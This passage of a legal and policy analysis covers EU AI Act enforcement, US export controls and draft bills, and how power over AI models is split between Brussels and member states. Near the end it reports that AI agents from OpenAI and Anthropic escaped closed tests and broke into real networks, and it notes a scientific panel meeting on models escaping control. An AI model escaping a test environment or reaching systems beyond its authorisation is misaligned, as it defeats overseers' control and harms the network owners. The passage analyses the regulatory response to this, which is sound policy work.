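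Article 93 applies only to providers. The Frankfurt host and the Lyon firm are not providers, because neither has heavily retrained the model and the developer did not exclude the EU market. National authorities have separate powers over finished AI systems, and could use those powers on the Lyon firm's product if they find it presents a risk.

The EU's Digital Services Act may offer another way to enforce limits. A site that hosts other people's files can become liable for illegal content if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. The definition of illegal content is broad and might cover a model published in breach of the AI Act, but this reading is untested. A specific duty for download sites would be clearer.

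The Commission would have trouble forcing the developer to take even the steps within its power. A company with no revenue or assets in the EU may ignore the fine. CEPS notes that DeepSeek's launch led to investigations in 13 jurisdictions and doubts that a legal representative helps much once copies spread. A company that wants European customers for its next model has more reason to cooperate, as do American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do business in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning both laboratories about safety incidents.

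A formal finding against the model would not stop an attacker who already had the file, but it could still reduce the model's use considerably. The host in Frankfurt would have to explain to its customers, and perhaps later to a court, why it kept selling access to a model that the Commission had found dangerous. Hospitals would also know what to defend against.

### Export controls and published weights

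US export rules require a licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to certain foreign countries or people. They generally do not cover software or technology that its owner has made freely available to the public. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 likewise controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but excluded published weights. *The open-weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this arrangement. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

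In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls directly to two models, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The legal basis was uncertain. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends its model a prompt and receives a reply.

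The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. Moonshot could have switched off its own service in the same way, but not the copies of K3 on other people's machines. Khawam therefore argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The plausible chokepoints are those where somebody still controls access: the chips needed to train and run a model, the service through which customers use it, and the developer's decision to publish it.

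Export controls are also badly suited to a Chinese model, because they govern what leaves the United States, and K3 came from abroad. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for American companies to supply or work with Moonshot, but it is less clear that it would forbid people from running a file they had already downloaded. Sanctions can cover more kinds of dealings, but the main US sanctions law does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", and courts relied on that exception when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. It is unsettled whether the exception covers model weights.

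Export controls on American open models would be easier to enforce, but another Just Security article explains that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse in the United States. Two commentators in Lawfare criticize the June order and reject its assumption that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

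### A licence to publish

Since controls work best before the upload, the US government might require American developers to get a licence before they publish weights. That raises a constitutional problem because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get official permission before they publish.

Courts have not decided whether model weights count as speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring an export licence to publish it on the internet was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals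 court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than the code in *Bernstein*. Programmers write source code and read each other's work, while weights are billions of numbers that an algorithm produced and no person can read. The argument for protecting weights is that researchers publish them to share results and other researchers study them. A court that followed *Corley* could accept this argument and still allow limits aimed at a model's ability to break into computers, though it would be more hostile to a rule aimed at the political views in a model's output.

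*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that lawmakers build free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. The Supreme Court set out what these protections can include in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, a court must promptly review any refusal, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The Court has since relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on what someone wants to say, so the government would try to argue that a weights licence is that kind of permit.

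For a model release, a fixed deadline would help developers, who lose money and research time while they wait, but it would also put pressure on testers, since some dangerous abilities appear only after weeks of testing. Lawmakers could allow one extension if early tests produced specific evidence of danger, and require a judge to approve any further extension.

### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

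In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create powers of this kind. They had published no text, and the details here come from Stan's summary of a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

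The right to sue would give developers less protection than *Freedman* required film censors to give, because developers would have to bring the case themselves while their models stayed blocked. If a court treated weights as speech, this part of the bill would be vulnerable.

Three members of the House of Representatives, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act's main provisions. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for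 unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require people to oversee their development.

Unlike the Senate draft, the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, calls the Act "a floor – not a ceiling" and says it would include civil penalties and emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers.

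Two more bills would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues compare this to what the Trump administration already does in practice. The administration has not published its framework, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear even which models it covers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Its July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any substantial modification (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). That could leave out strong open models such as Kimi K2.5, which is probably below even the EU's lower threshold.

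The power to block the release of an American open-weight model would be most useful just before the upload, when the SAFE AI Act's evaluators could already be on site. An emergency order after publication could make companies within US jurisdiction stop serving the model, if the final text covers hosts as well as developers, but it could not retrieve the weights. Liability is harder to design, because few developers would risk publishing a capable model if they had to pay for harm done by copies that strangers had altered, but if any alteration ended their liability, an attacker could end it with a few hours of fine-tuning. Congress could instead hold developers liable for harm they should have foreseen and tested for before publishing, including harm from predictable alterations.

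Neither proposal would give the US government much control over a developer like Moonshot, which has no reason to admit American evaluators to its Beijing offices. The government could act only against the companies in the United States that host or use the model.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models stay about three months behind closed ones, the public will be able to download models stronger than today's best closed ones more than a year before those measures begin.

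## How EU law divides power between Brussels and national governments

The American bills differ on whether states could add stronger rules to a federal law, and the EU has settled much of the same question for its own members. The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that contain them. A government that wants stricter rules for training runs or open releases can adopt only those that EU law permits, and it permits few for commercial models.

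### Who supervises what

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The Commission must give this work to the AI Office. The official reason, in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of expertise at EU level. A national authority that suspects a model provider of breaking the chapter's rules can ask the Commission to act, but it cannot enforce those rules itself.

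Article 88 of the AI Act determines only who may enforce the EU's rules on models. It does not by itself forbid national governments to pass other rules. The obstacle to national rules comes from the Act's legal basis in the single market.

National authorities are the main supervisors of AI systems, meaning the finished products. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, each member state must appoint one or more market surveillance authorities, which can investigate companies and enforce the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses.

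A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved some supervision of AI systems to Brussels. Under the new wording, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office is the only supervisor of two groups of systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Because the rule covers corporate groups, a company can no longer change its supervisor by putting its model and its app in separate subsidiaries.

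National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company made both the model and the product. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that helps run critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and banks provide. The AI Office supervises a company that uses a system but doesn't provide it only if the company belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

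| Example | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The model behind ChatGPT | AI Office |
| ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| A French start-up's legal assistant, built on OpenAI's model | French authority |
| A Danish hospital's use of ChatGPT | Danish authority |
| A medical device whose maker also trained the general-purpose model inside | National authority |

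National authorities and the AI Office depend on each other. A national authority with good reason to suspect a system in the AI Office's remit can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. If a national investigation of a high-risk system stalls because the authority cannot get information about the underlying model, the AI Office can compel the provider to supply it and must pass on what is relevant within 30 days. Before the AI Office takes a system off a country's market, it must notify that country's authority.

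Inspections also need national help. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, also added by the amendment, allows AI Office staff to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its employees and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is needed. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

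These inspection powers apply to the AI systems in the AI Office's remit, not to models as such. Officials investigating ChatGPT could use the powers to enter OpenAI's premises in the EU, but the article gives officials no general right to enter a data centre and check a training run. The Commission has separate powers over models, which rely on demands for information and technical access.

### The single market as a legal basis

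The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty article mentions AI safety. Lawmakers based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU align national laws so that the single market works. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that made the July amendments, cites the same article. Under Article 114 the Council decides by qualified majority, so no single government can veto a law.

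A law based on Article 114 may protect health or safety, and it should aim for a high level of protection, but it must also remove real obstacles to trade between member states or prevent likely ones. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertising on things like ashtrays and café parasols did nothing to help that trade.

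Rules for models on sale meet this test easily. If France required one set of safety tests and Poland another, a developer would have to pass both to sell in both countries. The case for EU rules is weaker for a model that nobody outside the developer will use, since there is little trade to protect. That may be one reason the Act ties most duties to placing a model on the market.

A member state's freedom to add its own rules depends on the kind of harmonisation. An EU law can set a minimum that governments are free to exceed, as the NIS2 Directive does for cybersecurity. It can also harmonise fully, in which case national rules on the same matter may be neither weaker nor stricter. The Court applied this principle in *Ratti* (1979). Italy had prosecuted an Italian solvent seller whose labels met an EU directive but lacked details that Italian law required. The Court held that Italy could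 not enforce the stricter rule.

The AI Act's first recital points to full harmonisation. It says the Act prevents member states from imposing "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises them. The Act authorises a few, such as stricter national limits on live facial recognition and stronger protections for workers, but it has no similar clause for training runs or published weights.

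A government can still argue over where the harmonised area ends. The recital mentions systems but not models, although a separate chapter of the Act regulates models in detail. The single market is a shared responsibility, so member states may legislate on whatever the EU has not yet regulated. Most disputes over national AI laws would therefore be about whether the Act already covers the matter, including whether EU lawmakers deliberately left it unregulated.

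Article 114 also lets governments adopt stricter rules, but only in narrow circumstances. To introduce a new rule in a harmonised area, a state needs new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that state. It must notify the Commission, which normally has six months to approve or reject the rule. The risk that someone will use an AI model to attack hospitals or make a pathogen is neither environmental nor specific to one country, so a state would find it hard to justify a rule on these grounds under this exception.

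### What stays national

Under the EU treaties, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act does not change that. The Act also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. So France could set its own conditions for a model that a company trains only for the French armed forces. If the company also sold the model to hospitals, the Act would apply.

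Governments cannot escape EU law just by citing security as the reason for a measure. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law covered a British requirement that telecoms companies hand data to the intelligence agencies. The requirement's purpose was national security, but EU law still applied because the duty fell on private companies. A court could reason the same way about a law that required commercial AI developers to seek a security clearance.

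Criminal law is also mostly national. Governments can punish people who use a model for fraud, blackmail or hacking, though EU directives set minimum rules for some offences. Under *Ratti*, a government cannot enforce a product rule that conflicts with EU law, even if it puts the rule in its criminal code.

Governments and local councils decide whether a company may build a data centre, subject to EU environmental law. In 2022 the Dutch government stopped councils in most of the Netherlands from approving the very largest ones because of the land and energy they use. Such decisions can limit training without mentioning AI. A site with 10,000 H100 chips would need

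10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁹ FLOP per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at top speed, and longer in practice. A country that refuses the power connection prevents the run. But officials who grant a permit usually consider noise, water, land and electricity, and a permit that capped the size of training runs would be an AI rule in planning law. It would raise the same conflict with the AI Act as an open licensing law.

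National governments have more freedom when they buy AI systems than when they regulate them. A ministry buying a chatbot can require that it pass security tests or run on the ministry's own machines. For larger contracts, EU procurement law requires the ministry to treat bidders from all member states equally and to set only conditions that relate to what it is buying. A large public sector can influence developers this way, though developers can ignore the conditions if they do not want the contract.

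The EU and national governments share control over exports. An EU regulation sets a common list of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, and national authorities issue the export licences. Article 9 of the regulation also lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. This power covers exports from the EU, not sales between member states. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to control exports of advanced chip-making machines.

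### A licence for the largest training runs

A member state might require a licence for every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP on its territory. The developer would have to describe the run, its security and its planned tests, and a national agency could refuse permission. A developer that intends to market the model already has to notify the Commission of a run this large.

This law would probably conflict with the AI Act when it applied to models meant for the EU market. The Act already sets out what providers of such models must do about systemic risk, and it does not require permission to train. A national agency could stop a model that the Commission would have allowed. The Act's notification duty also begins before training ends, which suggests that lawmakers considered that stage and chose to require notice rather than permission. If several countries adopted licences with different tests,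 developers would face the kind of differing national rules that Article 114 exists to prevent.

The government could reasonably reply that the Act and the licence apply on different grounds. According to the scope provision in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's reach depends on where a provider markets its model. The licence would depend on where the computers are, and would not stop anyone from selling a model trained in Texas. The government could also argue that Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and so leaves that stage to the member states. The opposite reading is that lawmakers wanted to keep development free of such burdens, and that a national licence would defeat their purpose. Neither the text nor any ruling settles which reading is right.

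Even if the Act left room for the licence, the treaties' rules on free movement would limit it. The licence could restrict a Spanish developer that wants to rent a data centre in the licensing state, or a company from another member state that wants to build one there. The Court accepts such a permit scheme only if it serves an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. The criteria must be objective and known in advance, and applicants must be able to challenge a refusal in court.

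A narrower national law would have the best chance of complying with EU law. A member state could license training runs for its own defence ministry, or require every large computing site to meet physical security standards, regardless of what the machines are used for. A licence based on whether the finished model might be dangerous would overlap most with the Commission's work.

### A ban on publishing certain weights

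A second government might ban publishing the weights of any model that gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. This ban would conflict with EU law more clearly than the licence would. In the Commission's view, uploading weights places a model on the market, which is the activity the Act harmonises. EU lawmakers also set duties for open release rather than leaving each country to decide whether it is lawful.

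The Commission can also keep a dangerous model off the market itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available". It can do so only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage and there is initial evidence that the provider broke the Act. A worried government could therefore ask the Commission to act, which makes a separate national ban harder to justify as necessary.

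That route has a gap, because the provider of a dangerous model below the compute threshold may have broken no rule. The Commission would first have to designate the model and then show that the provider had breached its new duties. A government could argue that its ban covers the period until then. The Court might be somewhat sympathetic to that argument in an emergency, but it would probably see a permanent ban as a way around the designation procedure.

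The ban would also be hard to enforce against websites based in other EU countries. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive, an online service generally follows the rules of the country where it is established. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought against Austria, that a state may not impose general duties on platforms established elsewhere in the EU. Belgium therefore could not easily apply a general publication ban to a download site in Ireland.

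Lawyers would disagree more about some variants. One is a ban on non-commercial publication, for example by university researchers. The Act covers only commercial supply, so this ban might fall outside the harmonised area, though it would still have to respect academic freedom and freedom of expression. Another is an offence of publishing a model with intent to help someone commit an attack. This would probably survive a legal challenge because it punishes a criminal purpose and does not restrict ordinary releases.

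The third variant uses export control. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, making software available electronically to people outside the EU is an export. A government could put certain weights on a national list and argue that a public upload needs a licence, since anyone can download the file. But the common EU list exempts software in the public domain, and a developer would object that the government is using an export rule to restrict publication inside the single market. The argument is untested for model weights, but it may still be the most promising legal route for a government determined to act alone, because the regulation expressly allows national lists.

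### A duty to report incidents

The third law is milder. It requires companies to tell a national agency when an AI model causes a serious security incident, such as a break-in at a hospital.

If the duty falls on the provider of a model with systemic risk, it overlaps with Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires the provider to report to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". A government could argue that its law defines when a national report is appropriate. The provider could reply that the phrase requires a case-by-case judgement under EU law. A rule that only required a copy of the report already sent to Brussels would add little work and might well survive a legal challenge. A rule with its own deadline, form and definition of an incident would be much more doubtful, since each of the 27 countries could set different requirements.

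The conflict is plainer for high-risk AI systems in the AI Office's remit. Since the July amendment, their providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. A national law that required the provider to send the same report directly to that authority would undo this arrangement. In a recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Parliament and Council also ask authorities to prevent overlaps and divergent enforcement between national and EU rules, but a recital does not bind governments as an article would.

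The law would be legally safest if it applied to the hospital. The NIS2 Directive already requires larger hospitals to give an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and it lets countries demand more. A government could require the hospital to also report whether an AI agent seems to have carried out the attack. The agency would then learn about the incident from the victim, and the law would impose nothing on the model's provider. But the agency would miss incidents that a developer noticed and contained before they harmed anyone in the country.

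A government must notify the Commission of draft technical rules on products and online services, then wait at least three months for comments, so objections to any of these laws would normally come before a court case. If the government skips this step, national courts must refuse to apply the rules against companies. If it adopts the law over the Commission's objections, the Commission can take the state to the Court of Justice. A developer can also challenge the law in a national court, which must set aside any provision that conflicts with EU law. The national court can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Act.

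### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may ask for a model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. It may also make the provider turn off logging so that the company cannot watch how officials test the model. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

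Before August, the EU had to rely on companies' cooperation. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said companies would have to comply with requests for such access once the new powers took effect.

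The AI Office used the first of these powers on 24 August. It sent questions to more than 30 model providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, had found the earlier supervision very cooperative. The new letters showed that the AI Office expected companies to have their documents ready.

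It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough people to examine the answers. In late July, Stan reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official who counted 145 people across the whole AI Office, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Those two teams together have just over two people for each provider that received a letter, and they have other work. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The July amendment added to the AI Office's workload by giving it more AI systems to supervise, in addition to models.

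Outside experts fill some of the gap. The scientific panel has 60 independent members, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to a dangerous model or a false report that its staff would have missed.

Member states were supposed to have their national authorities in place by 2 August 2025. In July 2026 EU lawmakers acknowledged that delays in setting up national governance, along with late technical standards, had made compliance harder than expected. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* still warned that effective enforcement would depend on states properly appointing and funding these authorities. The delays do not stop the Commission from investigating a model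 provider, but they matter more when a dangerous open-weight model is already inside other companies' products, because a national authority then has to deal with most of those products. A state without a working authority would also struggle to send the AI Office a well-reasoned request.

### The dispute over incidents during testing

The first serious test of the Commission's powers concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, officials found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said on 14 October, without naming the two companies, that the AI Office had asked providers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. A few days earlier, the scientific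 panel had held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

Lawyers question whether the Act covers the incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes testing. The exclusion would not apply to tests of a model already on sale. It also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real networks. But the Act defines such testing as deliberate, so an accidental escape from a closed test fits the definition poorly. The Commission's better argument may be that the duty to assess systemic risk applies throughout a model's life, though this would hardly help with a model that the company used only for research.

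Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and that the Commission wanted to know whether any of the victims were based in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

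The outcome will also affect national governments. If the Commission establishes that the Act covers testing inside a laboratory, member states will find it harder to argue that the EU left training and testing unregulated. If the companies win on the research exemption, a government that wants to license large training runs will have a better argument that EU law allows it.

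## The arguments for EU-level and for national rules

EU law gives national governments little room to regulate commercial models on their own. EU lawmakers could add a clause to the AI Act that lets member states license training runs, or they could give the Commission the power to issue the licences. Which is better depends mostly on practical matters, such as where models come from and who can inspect them.

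### The case for EU rules

Supporters of EU-level rules make four arguments. A model released in one member state is soon available in all of them, so no country can protect itself with its own rules. If national rules differed, developers would settle in the country with the laxest ones. Few people know how to test these models, so the 27 national governments could not all hire enough of them. Finally, a foreign company has more reason to obey rules that cover a market of about 450 million people than those of a single country.

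The point about availability is correct for a published file, which someone in Tallinn can download as easily as someone in Lisbon. It is less true of a model that runs only on its developer's machines, because the developer can turn away customers from one country. Availability gives supporters of EU rules a good argument against purely national rules on release, but the argument applies nearly as well to purely European rules, because a file uploaded in Beijing or San Francisco also reaches Tallinn, and most of the strongest models come from China and the United States.

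While the EU was drafting the Act, the German open-source AI group LAION and its supporters warned in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* that treating all foundation models (then the usual name for general-purpose models) as high-risk could "drive investment in AI overseas". A supporter of EU rules can extend this worry about companies leaving Europe to moves within it, which are easier because a company that goes from Paris to Dublin keeps all its European customers. However, the letter gives no evidence that anyone had moved, and many of its backers stood to gain from lighter rules.

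Whether a developer could avoid a national duty by moving depends on what triggers the duty. If France imposed a duty on everyone who sells a model in France, a developer could not escape it by moving to Ireland. If France imposed a duty on everyone who trains a model there, a developer could escape it by renting chips in another country, without moving its staff. Relocation is therefore a serious problem for a national training licence but a minor one for national rules on sale. An EU training licence has the same problem, because a developer could avoid it by training in Texas unless the licence were a condition of selling in the EU.

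Expertise is scarce. If the AI Office's 38 AI safety staff were spread evenly over the member states, each country would have one or two, which is too few to test a frontier model. Some countries also divide the work among several regulators. Finland's system for supervising the AI Act involves 15, according to MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU’s AI Act takes effect* (2026). That may suit finished products, since a medical regulator knows medical devices, but it would make little sense for 15 Finnish teams to test the same language model.

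This is a reason to have a few strong testing teams, but they need not be in Brussels. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a single country and has done some of the best public testing of recent models. Small member states would gain most from sharing a team, because they are least able to build their own.

The evidence is mixed on whether the EU has more bargaining power than a single country. In one CEPS scenario, developers of open models gradually adopt safer release practices, partly to keep access to the European market. Yet the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait for access to Claude Mythos, while the British institute, a respected laboratory, had already tested a preview version and found that it completed expert-level hacking tasks more than 70% of the time. At that point, the Commission could not yet demand access. The EU's size matters most when a company wants European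 customers but is unwilling to cooperate.

The EU's size gave it no say when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its models worldwide in June. The Commission, too, fears acting alone. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues were undecided about tightening regulation because doing so might harm Europe if other countries did not follow.

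### The case for national rules

Voters will blame their own government if an attacker uses AI to shut down its hospitals or banks. Germans debated whether attackers might use Claude Mythos against the financial system, as Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. In June, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up a testing institute.

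Defenders of EU rules can reply that a government responsible for security needs information and emergency powers, and that its own rules for models would add little. A German licence for training runs, for example, would not have applied to Mythos, which an American company developed. This reply is convincing for training rules but weaker for emergencies, because a government that expects an attack within days will not want to wait for an authority in another country to decide, even if that authority is better informed.

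Another argument for national rules is that national governments can act faster. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said after the summer's hacking incidents that the Commission's working methods did not suit such rapid change. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours under powers it already had.

Governments have been much slower at setting up new authorities. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that a week before the August 2025 deadline, not all member states had formally designated the authorities that the AI Act requires. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, trace the German institute to a commitment Germany made in Seoul in 2024. The formal decision came about two years later, on 8 June 2026, and a small initial team was reportedly working by early August.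 A national authority is likely to be faster than the Commission if it already has the staff and the legal power, but not otherwise.

The new institutes support the case for national testing more than the case for national rules. The German government says its institute will complement the AI Office and have no regulatory role. German interest groups wanted it to have no such role so that developers would trust it and cooperate with it. France has its own testing body, INESIA, and the two governments agreed that the institutes would work together, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*.

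It is less clear what a national institute should do when it finds that a model is dangerous. Wählisch counts this among the most consequential choices Germany has yet to make. If the institute finds that a model can attack power stations, only the Commission can enforce the Act against its provider. But a developer that expects its voluntary cooperation to lead to a fine may stop cooperating. One answer would be to agree in advance which findings the institute must pass to the Commission, so that developers know the terms before they grant access.

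Supporters of national rules can also argue that countries should try different rules and copy the ones that work. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". New York has already drawn on California's law on frontier developers for its own.

Brandeis's condition, that one state's experiment should not put the others at risk, holds fairly well for rules about training. If Spain licensed large runs, other governments could learn how long approval takes, whether inspectors can verify a developer's compute figures, and whether developers leave. They could not learn whether the licence prevents catastrophes, because these are too rare to count. The condition fails for rules about release. A country that allows a dangerous model to be published exposes its neighbours to it, and repealing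 the law would not end that exposure.

### A data centre has an address

Large training runs take place in buildings that inspectors can visit, which favours a national role in supervising training. National authorities know where these buildings are because they approved the construction and the power connection, and even the AI Office needs their help when a company resists an inspection.

Purely national thresholds would leave a gap, however. Suppose that Sweden, Finland and Denmark each required a licence for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP on their own territory. A developer could divide a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among data centres in the three countries. Each government would find

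1.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is half its threshold, and nobody would require a licence. Spreading a run over several sites costs more, but it is technically possible. The three governments could agree to count the whole run wherever it took place, but each would then need the others' figures and a common method of counting.

The EU could set the threshold and the method, and national inspectors could check the sites. The EU already supervises its largest banks in a similar way. The European Central Bank makes the decisions, and national supervisors supply many of the staff. But the arrangement would cover only training runs inside the EU, and most of the largest take place elsewhere.

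A published model file, unlike a training run, is not tied to one place. The developer may be in Paris, the download site may belong to an American company, and within hours there may be copies on every continent. The member state with the loosest rules on release therefore in effect decides for the rest. If 26 forbid the publication of a model and one allows it, people in all 27 can download it. National differences have a more limited effect on the oversight of training, because states that inspect large training runs still know what is happening in their own data centres even if another state does not inspect them.

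Companies that host very large models can be identified and located, so a national authority could order one of them to stop offering a model if national or EU law gave it that power. But the authority could not decide whether the weights should be published, because others would already have decided to publish them.

The right level may therefore differ between training runs and model releases. National authorities are well placed to verify what happens during a training run, while a decision about publication needs to cover as many countries as possible. The main drawback of deciding at EU level is that a government that finds the decision too lax is still bound by it.

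### What France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023

National governments still pursue their own interests when the EU makes the rules. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose obligations on developers of foundation models. By mid-November, Spain, which was leading the negotiations for the member states, had proposed a compromise under which all developers of foundation models would have basic transparency and documentation duties, and those whose models were used at large scale would have heavier ones.

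France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and a two-tier system, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how the model works and what its limits are. The card could include the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias and security studies. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but they might be introduced later if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the problem, and only after the authorities had studied what went wrong.

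For example, under the three governments' plan, the law would cover the ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model that powered it (Fortune, 2023).

The paper mattered because France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block a law in the Council. Governments can do so if at least four of them vote against it and they represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three represent about 47%. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP that after one meeting he would have put the chance of success at 10% at most.

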